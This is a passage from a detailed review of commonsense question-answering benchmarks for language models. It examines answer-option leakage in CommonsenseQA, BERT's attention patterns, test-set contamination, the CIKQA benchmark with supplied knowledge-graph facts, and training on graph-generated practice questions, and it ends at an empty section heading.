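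Tamborrino and colleagues attribute the contrast to the source of the wrong answers. In SWAG and HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong answers, while the right answers are human text. RoBERTa was trained on human writing, so it scores human text higher. CommonsenseQA's options come from ConceptNet and crowd workers, so RoBERTa can't use this difference to pick the right answer.

The way workers wrote the questions is a stronger reason to expect a low baseline. Each of the three concepts in a group is the right answer to one of the group's questions, so a model given only "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" has no basis for preferring one of them. If it learned to recognise the two added distractors, it could guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. It could do better only if the added distractors gave clues to the right answer, for instance because workers chose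 them to resemble it.

An untrained model would not pick up such hints, so the 22.0% score does not rule them out. Fine-tuning a model on the options alone, as Chen and colleagues did for CODAH, would be a stricter test. Even a score of 33% on that test would be far below the 68.7% that RoBERTa reaches when it also sees the question.

*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) used the same principle without a graph. Workers wrote several plausible endings for each short story, then questions that each make a different ending the best one. They found much less leakage from the options than in two older reading tests. A model trained on other reading questions scored 60.2%, compared with 92.5% for people. After training on the new questions, it scored 92.1%. Reducing leakage therefore did not keep the test hard for a model trained on it, and the higher score does not show whether the model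 learned to reason about stories or only how these questions work.

It is less clear whether the CommonsenseQA result holds for mCSQA, the multilingual version. Sakai and colleagues cite Tamborrino and colleagues' finding and argue that mCSQA should also be free of such clues, because they separated writing questions from answering them and shuffled the options. But shuffling removes only clues from the position of the options. A language model wrote two of the five options in mCSQA, and machine-written wrong answers gave away the correct ones in SWAG. Testing models on the answer options alone would show whether mCSQA has the same problem.

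### Links between question and answer

A model could also take a shortcut by associating a word in the question with a word in the answer. Cui and colleagues tested the simplest version by counting how often words occur together in a million English Wikipedia articles. The option that appeared most often with the question concept was the right answer in only 18.2% of questions, slightly below chance. This rules out raw co-occurrence with the question concept as a shortcut, but a model could still associate an option with the rest of the question.

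RoBERTa does make strong associations of this kind before it has seen a single training question. Tamborrino and colleagues hid the question's words one at a time and measured how well RoBERTa recovered each from the remaining words and an option:

score(option) = Σₖ log P(question wordₖ | the other question words, option)

Every option is judged on the same question words, so an option's own length and frequency matter less. This method scored 47.8%, compared with 37.4% when RoBERTa instead rated how probable the option's words were after the question. Hiding up to four neighbouring words at once raised the method's score to 56.1%.

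RoBERTa's 56.1% without training on the questions is about what BERT-large scored in 2018 after training, though on different questions. Because RoBERTa had seen no training questions, it could not have learned the question writers' habits, so its score must come from what it learned from ordinary text about which words and situations go together. Whether that counts as common sense depends on how strictly one defines the term, but the score does not reflect a defect in the dataset.

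### BERT's attention to the question concept

Cui and colleagues then examined BERT's attention weights to see whether it uses the link that ConceptNet records between the question concept and the answer. These weights determine how much information each word takes in from the others when BERT processes a sentence. The smaller BERT model computes 144 sets of them, in 12 layers of 12 "attention heads". Cui and colleagues used the weight from the answer to the question concept, for example from "waterfall" to "river", as a measure of the strength of the commonsense link.

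They first checked which word of the question received the most attention weight from the right answer. Random weights would pick the question concept 10.5% of the time. Before any training on CommonsenseQA, the best of the 144 heads picked it 46.8% of the time, and the average head 12.4%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 49.2% and 17.4%. A few heads tracked the question concept, but most did not. Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat, because the question concept is usually one of the main content words, and a head that favoured nouns would pick it more often than chance without any commonsense knowledge.

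The more telling experiment compared the five options of each question. In the top layer of the fine-tuned model, BERT chose the option with the strongest link in 45.9% of cases, averaged over the heads, compared with 20% expected by chance. BERT answered 20.9% of questions correctly when none of the 12 heads gave the right answer the strongest link, and all 36 questions correctly when all 12 heads did. As a control, Cui and colleagues used the weight from each option to a marker at the start of the input, from which BERT computes its final score. The option with the largest weight matched BERT's choice only 18.9% of the time.

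Attention weights show where a network takes information from, but not how much that information affects the answer. Cui and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a method that estimates how the output would change as each weight grows from zero to its actual value. Agreement with BERT's choice was then 35.7% for the link and 29.8% for the control, a gap of 6 points instead of 27.

They also switched heads off. Accuracy fell faster when they began with the heads whose links best matched the answers, which is evidence that BERT needs those heads. It is weaker evidence that BERT needs the link, because a head also carries other information. When they read the answer from the eleventh layer instead of the twelfth, average agreement between link and choice dropped from 45.9% to 26.7%, but accuracy fell only from 58.6% to 56.5%. BERT evidently managed almost as well with much less of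 the link, although the link had not vanished, since the best single head in the eleventh layer still agreed 46.6% of the time.

Cui and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on relevant commonsense cues and not on superficial patterns, though they note that the link accounts for only part of the useful knowledge. Their results support the narrower claim that BERT tends to choose options it connects strongly to the question concept. Such a connection is enough to reject the random distractors on which BERT-large scored 92.3%, but it cannot show that BERT worked out which of several river-related places would let a person catch water in an upright cup.

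### Test questions in the training text

A model may also answer correctly because the test questions, or close copies of them, appeared in its training text. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways it happens. Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. They may also train on question-and-answer collections that resemble the test, and some add test questions on purpose to raise their leaderboard rankings.

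The scale of contamination varies widely. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Gevers and colleagues found much less for WinoGrande when they searched two public training corpora for complete sentences from its 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public. They found none in The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models. In RedPajama, which they treat as the training text of Meta's LLaMA 1, they found 22 (1.7%), each appearing once and all in academic papers.

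LLaMA 1 was not significantly more accurate on those 22 questions than on the others. With so few questions, the comparison could easily miss an effect, and for one of the four model sizes the difference was close to significant (p = 0.054). But even if a model had memorized all 22 answers and would otherwise have guessed, it would gain only about 11 right answers, or 0.9 points.

Gevers and colleagues also reworded the questions so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. They did the same for 100 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, WinoGrande's much older predecessor. RedPajama contains 58.2% of the Winograd Schema Challenge.

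| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Winograd, original | Winograd, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |
| LLaMA 1, 65 billion | 77% | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |

The larger drops on the older test are consistent with models having memorised part of it. Memorisation cannot explain Pythia's 11-point drop on WinoGrande, though, because Pythia's training text contained none of that test's sentences. Gevers and colleagues suspect other regularities in the data. But moving the blank also changed the scoring, from the probability of the words after the option to the probability of the option itself. They acknowledge that they cannot yet separate the effects of the new wording and the new scoring rule, and the experiments with Gopher's smaller relative show that a change in scoring can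 have a large effect.

*BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, comes closest to measuring contamination in tests built from graphs. It reports low contamination in the validation questions of commonsense datasets such as SocialIQA, and treats that rate as a likely upper limit for the test questions, whose answers are not public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched huge text collections for exact matches and found that OpenBookQA questions had reached the web because blogs and papers quote them as examples. Exact-match searches miss paraphrases and translations, so their counts are minimums.

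Models' exposure to CommonsenseQA is less well measured, but it differs between models and between versions of the test. BERT cannot have seen the questions, since Talmor and colleagues tested it in the paper that introduced them. Later models may well have seen them. Tamborrino and colleagues, for example, print the question about the upright cup with its answer, "waterfall", and academic papers are where the WinoGrande sentences turned up. The in-house split is more exposed than the official test, because all its answers have been public for years. The official test's answers are hidden, so a high score there is harder to get from memory.

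## A benchmark that supplies the relevant knowledge with each question

Even when a model doesn't rely on shortcuts, its score may reflect knowledge of facts, reasoning over them, or both. Zhang and colleagues introduced the CIKQA benchmark in 2022 to try to separate the two by giving the model facts from a knowledge graph with every question. Models did much better when those facts were sufficient to answer the question, but they were poor at judging whether the facts were sufficient.

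### Why a rising score is ambiguous

The idea grew out of earlier work by four of the six researchers. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares two questions about steel. In one, from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel, and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the ball or the table. In the other, a WinoGrande training question, the reader has to decide whether a steel property or a wooden one is harder. A model trained on the second question may learn that steel is hard and then get the first one right, but that would not help it with a question about styrofoam.

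There are too many everyday facts for any training set to cover, so Elazar and colleagues argue that training questions should teach a model the format of a task and that the facts should come from elsewhere. When they trained three language models on growing portions of WinoGrande, accuracy started low and mostly rose slowly, as it would if the models were learning facts a few at a time. But ALBERT improved suddenly after 500 questions. They consider that ALBERT may already have had many of the facts and that the training taught it to reason with them. They left that question open, and CIKQA takes it up.

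### Four tasks in one format

CIKQA has 14,599 questions from four sources, all with two options, so random guessing scores about 50%. The pronoun questions come from WinoGrande, the Winograd Schema Challenge and a similar older set. The COPA questions test cause and effect, and in the ATOMIC questions the model completes a triple. The last column gives the number of questions whose supplied facts people judged sufficient.

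| Task | Example (shortened) | Right answer | Wrong answer | Questions | With gold knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | The fish ate the worm. It was hungry. What was? | fish | worm | 4,375 | 670 (15%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Where can someone buy a teddy bear? | toy store | shelf | 598 | 59 (10%) |
| COPA | Why did I drink from the water fountain? | I was thirsty | I felt nauseous | 293 | 78 (27%) |
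| ATOMIC | What did PersonX want before buying the bike? | to have transportation | to be social | 9,333 | 2,200 (24%) |

For CommonsenseQA, Zhang and colleagues kept the right answer and one randomly chosen distractor, which makes the questions easier than the originals. For COPA and ATOMIC, they took the wrong option from events that have a different relation to the same starting event. If the question asks what eating causes, the right answer might be that the person is full and the wrong one that the person is hungry, which is a cause of eating. A model therefore can't reject the wrong option just for being off topic.

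ATOMIC supplies 64% of the questions and CommonsenseQA only 4%. The main results pool all four tasks, so they mostly reflect how well a model completes ATOMIC triples.

### How a question gets its facts

The facts come from three graphs, ConceptNet, GLUCOSE and ASER. Crowd workers built GLUCOSE by explaining events in stories. ASER, the largest of the three, is a graph of events and states that a program extracted from text. ATOMIC could not be a source because it already supplied questions.

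In the example of the fish and the worm, a program first replaces the question word with each option. Together with the original statement, this gives three sentences: "The fish ate the worm", "The fish is hungry" and "The worm is hungry".

The program then looks for the graph node closest in meaning to each sentence. A language model called SimCSE turns sentences and nodes into vectors, and the program compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

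similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. ASER has 194 million nodes, too many to compare one by one. A fast approximate search therefore finds 60 candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps the best one.

Finally, the program looks for paths in the graph between the matched nodes and keeps any it finds. The resulting subgraphs have an average of 2.75 edges.

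Suppose, using invented nodes, that "The fish ate the worm" matches "he eats it", "The fish is hungry" matches "he is hungry", and "The worm is hungry" matches "it is hungry". If an edge connects "he is hungry" to "he eats it" and no path starts at "it is hungry", the graph supports the fish as the answer, but the model still has to work out that "he" stands for the fish. If both hunger sentences matched the same node, the graph would support both options equally.

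A question entered the benchmark only if this search found something. The 598 CommonsenseQA questions are about 5% of the 12,102 public ones, so if Zhang and colleagues ran the search on all of them, the method failed on the other 95%. In the published version of their paper, they list limited coverage as a weakness and note that even the largest commonsense graphs cover only part of the questions in existing tests.

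ConceptNet supplied the facts for only 31 of the 598, although every CommonsenseQA question was made from it. This is probably because the program matches whole sentences, while ConceptNet's nodes are mostly words and short phrases. The scores are easier to interpret as a result, because a model can hardly use ConceptNet here to rule out an option that a worker made up, whereas it could on the original test.

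### Who decides that knowledge is sufficient

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each question with its two options and its subgraph. They chose the correct answer, then said whether the subgraph contained all the commonsense knowledge essential for answering the question. A subgraph counts as gold knowledge only if at least four of the five workers accepted it.

The workers' average agreement (kappa) on whether the knowledge was sufficient was 0.83. Raman and colleagues found only 0.19 when people rated the usefulness of paths, though a yes-or-no question about a whole subgraph may be easier to agree on. The workers could also see the options and usually knew the answer already, so they may have accepted facts that merely point towards the right option, without checking that the conclusion follows from them.

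Among the 14,599 questions for which the automatic search found something, it found sufficient facts, or gold knowledge, for 3,007, about one in five. The text of the 2022 version gives this share as 16.69%, which doesn't match the counts in its own table. Zhang and colleagues corrected it to 20.59% in the version published in 2023.

### Accuracy with retrieved and with gold knowledge

Zhang and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT as the language model throughout. They compared BERT alone with four other models. Three add a component for reading the graph: KagNet; GBR, which turns the graph into a sequence of paths; and MHKA, which reads the paths with a network of the same type as BERT. The fourth, which Bian, Han and colleagues introduced in 2021, writes the facts out as sentences for the language model to read. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

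| Model | 10 training questions | 100 | 1,000 | All 11,678 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 55.9% | 56.5% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| with KagNet | 55.5% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 71.5% |
| with GBR | 56.6% | 59.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| with MHKA | 60.5% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| with facts as sentences | 62.4% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| with facts as sentences, gold questions only | 80.9% | 82.2% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

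The test set has 1,462 questions. With all the training data, the three graph-reading models gained 1.2 to 1.4 points (17 to 20 questions) over BERT alone. These gains could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is at least 2.3 points if the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions. Writing the facts out as sentences, the simplest way of using the graph, again did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. It gained 4.2 points (61 questions), which is beyond the margin of error even if the models' mistakes are unrelated.

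On questions with gold knowledge, the sentence method reached 85.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 70.1% for BERT alone and conclude that external knowledge helps and that its quality matters a great deal. The comparison is unfair, as they note in their table, because the two scores come from different questions. They don't report how BERT alone scores on the gold questions after training on the same task mix.

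The gold questions could be easier for reasons unrelated to the supplied facts. Only 22% of them are pronoun questions, the hardest type, compared with 30% of the whole benchmark. If the sentence method only guessed on pronoun questions, it would need to score about 85% on the other tasks to reach 74.3% overall. With the same accuracy on each type of question, it would score 77% on the gold mix. The change of mix could therefore explain up to about three of the eleven points between 74.3% and 85.5%. The rest could come from the better facts, or graph searches may succeed more often on easier questions.

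The gold row also lists training sizes of 5,000 and 11,678 questions, which is puzzling because there are only 3,007 different gold questions, about 2,400 of them for training. The score for 1,000 questions, 84.3%, avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

The gold questions can account for most of the sentence method's overall gain of 4.2 points. BERT alone scored 70.1% on the whole test. If it scored the same on the gold questions, which make up a fifth of the test, raising that score to 85.5% would add about 3.2 points to the total. The insufficient subgraphs supplied with the other questions would then have contributed about one point.

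### Recognising insufficient knowledge

To test whether a model can recognise gold knowledge, Zhang and colleagues trained the sentence method to classify the supplied facts as gold or not gold, given a question and an answer. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The model reached about 65% after thousands of training examples and improved only slightly with more. If the test set was a tenth of the balanced data, it had about 600 examples and the margin of error was about four points. The model had therefore learned something, but it was still wrong on about one example in three. This would matter in use, because a system that reads facts from a graph without people to check them has to decide which ones to trust.

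Some errors may come from how the subgraphs were labeled. A subgraph counts as not gold even if three of the five workers accepted it, so a model that agreed with that majority would lose points. The 0.83 agreement suggests that such borderline cases are uncommon, so they probably explain only a small part of the gap.

The result is also a poor measure of whether a model knows what it knows. The classifier evaluates only a piece of text, while a person who says "I do not know" is also judging their own memory. BERT could have learned from its training text that hungry animals eat, and it could then answer the question about the fish even if the graph facts were useless.

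Newer models do much better at a related task. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked people to label whether 115 passages contained enough information to answer factual questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels on 93.0% after seeing one example, and on 87.0% with instructions alone. Because the questions were factual and the evidence was ordinary passages, these scores aren't directly comparable with the 65%. But they make it unlikely that language models in general are unable to judge whether they have enough information.

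Two other results from the same study are relevant to CIKQA. A program that only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the passage agreed with the human labels 80.9% of the time, so simple word matching can do well on such a task. Strong models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passage was insufficient, which shows how much they can rely on their own knowledge. Joren and colleagues found that when the models lacked that knowledge, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

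### Transfer between the four tasks

Zhang and colleagues assume that everyday facts are practically endless but the ways of reasoning over them are few. If so, a model that learns to reason on one task should be able to reason on another, provided it receives the facts. To test this, they trained on one task and tested on the other three, with and without the supplied facts. The table shows the published scores.

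| Trained on | Tested on | All questions, no facts | All questions, with facts | Gold only, no facts | Gold only, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | COPA | 62.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | ATOMIC | 56.3% | 70.6% | 60.4% | 91.1% |
| COPA | CommonsenseQA | 62.5% | 58.3% | 56.7% | 87.5% |
| COPA | ATOMIC | 49.8% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 76.1% |
| ATOMIC | CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 93.8% |
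| ATOMIC | COPA | 62.5% | 73.3% | 56.7% | 87.5% |
| Pronouns | CommonsenseQA | 37.5% | 52.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Pronouns | COPA | 75.0% | 53.2% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Pronouns | ATOMIC | 44.1% | 53.3% | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | Pronouns | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| COPA | Pronouns | 46.0% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| ATOMIC | Pronouns | 39.2% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

The scores of 75% to 94% with gold facts on CommonsenseQA and COPA rest on very few questions. Zhang and colleagues split each task 8:1:1 into training, development and test data, which leaves about six of the 59 gold CommonsenseQA questions and eight of the 78 gold COPA questions for testing. A model that answers seven of eight questions correctly scores 87.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

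The columns without facts also appear to be swapped. The full data should include about 60 CommonsenseQA and 30 COPA test questions, yet every score listed there is a multiple of 12.5%, as it would be with eight questions. The scores listed under the gold subset are multiples of one sixtieth or one thirtieth, which fits the full test sets. The gains from adding facts to CommonsenseQA and COPA are therefore unreliable, even without considering the small samples.

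ATOMIC gives firmer evidence, because even its gold test set has over 200 questions. A model trained on gold CommonsenseQA questions scored 91.1% on that set with facts, compared with 60.4% without them, or 56.3% if the columns are indeed swapped. Chance cannot explain a gain of more than 30 points on so many questions. The model trained on only 47 questions, four fifths of the 59 in the gold CommonsenseQA set, yet what it learned carried over to a task with a different source and style of question.

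Pronoun questions are the exception, with almost no transfer in either direction. Models trained on other tasks scored between 50.1% and 54.8% on pronoun questions when given the facts, and models trained on pronoun questions scored between 51.7% and 56.7% on the other tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harder reasoning, because the model has to match the people or things in the question to those in the graph and settle conflicts between paths. For one question, the search found a direct link from "I am drunk" to "I hit someone", and a longer path through "That is not fair" to "You kick me". The researchers suggest trusting the shorter path, since each extra node can add noise.

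The design of the pronoun questions suggests another reason. The Winograd Schema Challenge pairs sentences that differ by a word or so but have different answers. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Facts about trophies, suitcases and fitting are relevant to both sentences, so a model cannot succeed by choosing the option that the facts connect to the question. That strategy could work on the other three tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that the main inference those tasks need is finding the relevant paths, which they consider relatively easy. The transfer results may therefore show that one simple skill carries over, and not that models have learned a general way of reasoning.

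### Reading the answer or reasoning to it

Supplying gold facts may turn a commonsense question into reading comprehension, where the model only has to find the answer in the text. The speed of learning is consistent with this, since the sentence method scored 80.9% on gold questions after training on only ten questions. Ten examples cannot teach BERT much about the world, but they might teach it to pick the option whose words also appear in the facts. They might equally teach it the task format, after which it could use reasoning ability it already had, as Elazar and colleagues would hope.

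Zhang and colleagues report neither of two controls that could help decide between these explanations. The first would give the model the facts and the options without the question. The second would use no language model and choose the option that shares the most words with the facts.

Research on written explanations suggests the problem could be large. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied CoS-E and ECQA, two collections of explanations that crowd workers wrote for CommonsenseQA answers. People who saw an explanation and the answer options, but not the question, picked the right answer for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA ones.

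Sun and colleagues also sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they gave away the answer and whether they added background knowledge. About 52% gave away the answer, and most of those added no background knowledge. Only 59 explanations, or 4.8%, supplied knowledge without giving away the answer, which is what a test of inference needs. One of these is for a question about what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape. The explanation states that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, and the reader has to conclude that the ball would not be "full of air".

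CIKQA's facts come from a graph rather than from people explaining a known answer, so they should be less likely to state the answer outright. But the program searches for paths between the question and each option, and the workers then select the subgraphs that determine the answer. Sorting the 3,007 gold subgraphs as Sun and colleagues sorted explanations would show how many still require an inference.

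ChatGPT failed on the basketball question even with the explanation. It chose "punctured", which is true of a ball with a hole, and so missed the word "not". In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) added the human explanations to the prompts for ten CommonsenseQA questions that ChatGPT had answered wrongly. It then got four right with the CoS-E explanations and eight right with the ECQA ones. The ECQA explanations give away the answer more often, so this is what one would expect if the model was partly copying the answer from the explanation. With ten questions, the difference could be chance.

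Bian and colleagues also asked ChatGPT what knowledge each of about 220 questions required. On average, its lists included 84% of the knowledge that human judges considered necessary, but only 56% of the items it listed were necessary. Across 11 tests, ChatGPT generally answered questions more accurately when it was better at identifying the needed knowledge (a correlation of 0.77). The correlation between its accuracy and the correctness of its factual statements was 0.40, which was not statistically significant. This supports the view behind CIKQA that having facts and knowing which ones matter are different abilities.

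Zhang and colleagues present the supplied facts as a better way to evaluate models, not as a solution to commonsense reasoning. Since graphs can keep growing, a model that had learned to apply facts would improve whenever its graph did. This is a reasonable aim for a system that reads from a graph, but it leaves out a large part of common sense, because in daily life people have to work out for themselves which fact they need. The gold knowledge test, on which BERT did badly, restores some of that difficulty.

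### Later use of the benchmark

CIKQA appeared four years after BERT, and there is little sign that anyone has since tested newer models on it. In June 2026, Bar-Ilan University's record of the paper by Zhang and colleagues listed two Scopus citations. The paper's code on GitHub has had only two updates, and its instructions cover only BERT. The 65% is therefore a result about BERT and doesn't establish a limit for current models.

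Later tests of the underlying question have mostly used questions about facts. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes several guesses about what information is missing from a passage, then checks them against the text. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the supplied text only partly covers, where a model should answer some parts and decline the others. It also reviews earlier work in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The misleading case is close to the one CIKQA's workers had to judge, since a graph search usually returns something, and the results are often irrelevant.

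## Training on one graph and testing on unseen benchmarks

A model with common sense should do well on tests it has never trained on. Some of the transfer results from CIKQA suggest this is possible, but several rest on fewer than ten questions. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*. They turned knowledge graphs into hundreds of thousands of practice questions, trained the language model RoBERTa on them, and tested it on five benchmarks without using any of those benchmarks' training questions. RoBERTa improved on all five, by 3 to 22 points. The largest gains came on the two benchmarks made from the same graphs.

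### Turning triples into questions

Ma and colleagues made two sets of training questions. One has about 535,000 questions from ATOMIC. The other has 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Wikidata (a general store of facts), with extra wrong answers from Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images.

A program writes each triple as a sentence using a fixed template, then cuts off the second concept, which becomes the right answer. For example, (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) becomes the question "losing weight is for" with the answer "being healthier". For ATOMIC, the program also replaces the placeholders for people with names. One question reads "Robin takes the fifth. As a result, Robin wanted to", and the answer is "withhold information".

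The distractors are the second concepts of other triples, chosen at random from those that satisfy three rules. The examples apply to the question about losing weight.

| Rule | Triple it rejects |
|---|---|
| The relation must be the same | (gaining weight, CausesDesire, change appearance) |
| The first concepts must share no important word | (losing weight, UsedFor, feeling better) |
| The graph must not list the concept as a right answer to the question | (relaxing, UsedFor, feeling better) |

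The third triple fails because the graph also records that losing weight is for feeling better. The program ended up with "embedded software" and "buying things in store".

RoBERTa scores an option by recovering hidden words one at a time, as in Tamborrino and colleagues' method, but here the score s is the average log-probability of all the words in the question and the option. Training penalises the model unless the right option y beats each distractor by a margin η:

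penalty = (1/m) Σᵢ≠ᵧ max(0, η − sᵧ + sᵢ)

Here m is the number of options. Suppose η is 1, the right answer scores −2.0 and a distractor scores −2.4. The distractor contributes 1 + 2.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 to the sum, so training pushes the two scores further apart. A distractor that scored −3.5 would contribute nothing.

Ma and colleagues left the ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA's development and test questions out of the training data. They describe no similar precaution for ConceptNet, so the model may have trained on the triples behind some CommonsenseQA questions. By the earlier argument about the river questions, that training would help it reject the option a worker made up but not choose among the others.

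### Accuracy on the five benchmarks

The five benchmarks are CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, PIQA, WinoGrande and aNLI. In aNLI, the model reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. Ma and colleagues tested on the public development questions, between 1,221 and 1,954 per benchmark, and did not use them to choose settings.

| RoBERTa-large | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
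|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |
| No training on questions | 65.5% | 45.0% | 67.6% | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| Trained on ATOMIC questions | 70.8% | 64.2% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Trained on the other set | 70.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 54.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on both sets | 70.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| Trained on the benchmark itself | 85.6% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
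| People | 91.4% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

Training on both sets of practice questions gave RoBERTa 67% of the improvement it gets from training on CommonsenseQA itself, and 54% of the improvement it gets from training on SocialIQA. For the three benchmarks not built from these graphs, the shares were 41% on PIQA, 25% on aNLI and 16% on WinoGrande.

Sharing a source with the benchmark therefore helps, but it can't explain most of the gain on CommonsenseQA. ATOMIC wasn't used to make that benchmark, yet training on ATOMIC questions raised RoBERTa's score by 19.2 points, compared with 22.9 for the set that includes ConceptNet. The source mattered more on SocialIQA, where ATOMIC questions added 15.8 points and the other set added 7.5.

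Some benchmarks test details that the graphs do not record. *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (Oltramari, Francis and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by members of the same group, discusses a PIQA question about whether to wear a shawl on or under the shoulders. ConceptNet's AtLocation relation can link a shawl to shoulders but can't distinguish "on" from "under". The group tried to fill this gap with practice questions about positions from Visual Genome. In early results, only the SocialIQA score improved, by about two points.

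The language model also matters. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gained seven points on CommonsenseQA from both sets together but nothing on PIQA.

### Facts or practice at choosing

To separate the effect of the facts from that of the question format, Ma and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in plain text made of the same questions and their right answers, without distractors. With ATOMIC, this lowered its score on every benchmark except SocialIQA. On CommonsenseQA it scored 43.8%, slightly below RoBERTa without this extra training, compared with 64.2% after training on the same facts as multiple-choice questions. Plain text from the other set raised the CommonsenseQA score to 57.3%.

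Most of ATOMIC's benefit on CommonsenseQA thus came from practice at comparing options. That practice also teaches some knowledge, since the model learns from the options what is false as well as what is true. A stricter control would train the model on multiple-choice questions in the same format but about a topic unrelated to everyday life, so that any remaining gain would come from the format.

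*CAR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for another language model, DeBERTa-v3-large, which is about the same size as RoBERTa-large. Without training on questions, it averaged 45.6% on the five benchmarks, close to the 40.7% expected from guessing. After training on the ATOMIC questions, it averaged 71.8%. Its WinoGrande score rose from 50.3% to 76.0%, while RoBERTa reached 59.6% after training on the same questions.

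The ATOMIC questions contain no pronoun puzzles, and crowd workers wrote WinoGrande without using ATOMIC. DeBERTa had probably already learned much of the needed ability from its pretraining text, and the ATOMIC questions taught it to score answer options usefully. If so, its high score is good evidence about the language model but weak evidence that the graph supplied common sense.

### Distractors that are also right answers

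A graph never records every true fact, so the program can pick a distractor that is also right. One practice question begins "A person can", and its options include expressing boredom and checking the snow level, both of which are true. Five researchers answered a sample of 50 questions from each set, with three judgments per question. They were right on 78.0% of the ATOMIC questions and 80.7% of the others, and some of their errors came from unfair or ungrammatical questions.

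Ma and colleagues tried keeping only the questions that simple programs could not easily answer, a method researchers use to remove giveaways from benchmarks. RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 64.2% to 46.4% when it was trained on the filtered ATOMIC questions. Many of the remaining questions were hard only because a distractor was also correct, so training on them taught the model to reject true statements.

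CAR fixes how wrong answers are sampled. Suppose a question asks what someone who arrives at a bar wants, and the recorded answer is to relax. ATOMIC also records that someone at a casino wants to have a drink. "Bar" and "casino" share no words, so the original rules allow "have a drink" as a wrong answer, even though it is plausible. CAR looks up broader categories for the things in each event. Because a bar and a casino are both entertainment places, it does not use answers from one event as distractors for a question about the other.

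Three experts checked 300 questions made by each method. The share of questions with at least one distractor that was also a correct answer fell from 45.7% to 22.7%. CAR also adds more general facts to the graph, for example that someone who does sport wants to rest. With DeBERTa, the distractor filter alone raised the average over the five benchmarks from 71.8% to 73.3%, and adding the general facts raised it to 73.9%. The margin of error for such an average is about one point, so the evidence is stronger for the distractor filter than for the added facts.

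Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *QADYNAMICS*, filtered the questions after the program had made them. They trained RoBERTa on the full set, saved copies of the model at several stages, and recorded each copy's confidence in every option. They dropped each question's most easily rejected distractor. They also removed questions where the model had little confidence in the answer marked correct, or where its confidence in that answer was too close to its confidence in a distractor. These two filters removed about 33,000 questions, just under 5% of the total.

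DeBERTa trained on the hardest third of the cleaned questions averaged 76.0%, compared with 73.0% for all the original questions. The steps can be separated:

| Training questions for DeBERTa | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 73.0% |
| Random third | 72.7% |
| Hardest third | 73.5% |
| Hardest third, easiest distractor dropped | 74.5% |
| Hardest third, easiest distractor dropped, suspect questions removed | 76.0% |

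The three-point gain is less secure than it looks. Training on a random half of the questions gave an average of only 69.8%, mainly because of a low WinoGrande score, so changing the training sample can move the average as much as the repair did. Shi and colleagues also compared more than 20 versions on the five benchmarks and highlighted the best, which tends to favour a lucky result. Five graduate students judged samples of 100 questions and found false distractors in 32% of the hardest third before cleaning and 25% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

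### Longer questions and added pictures

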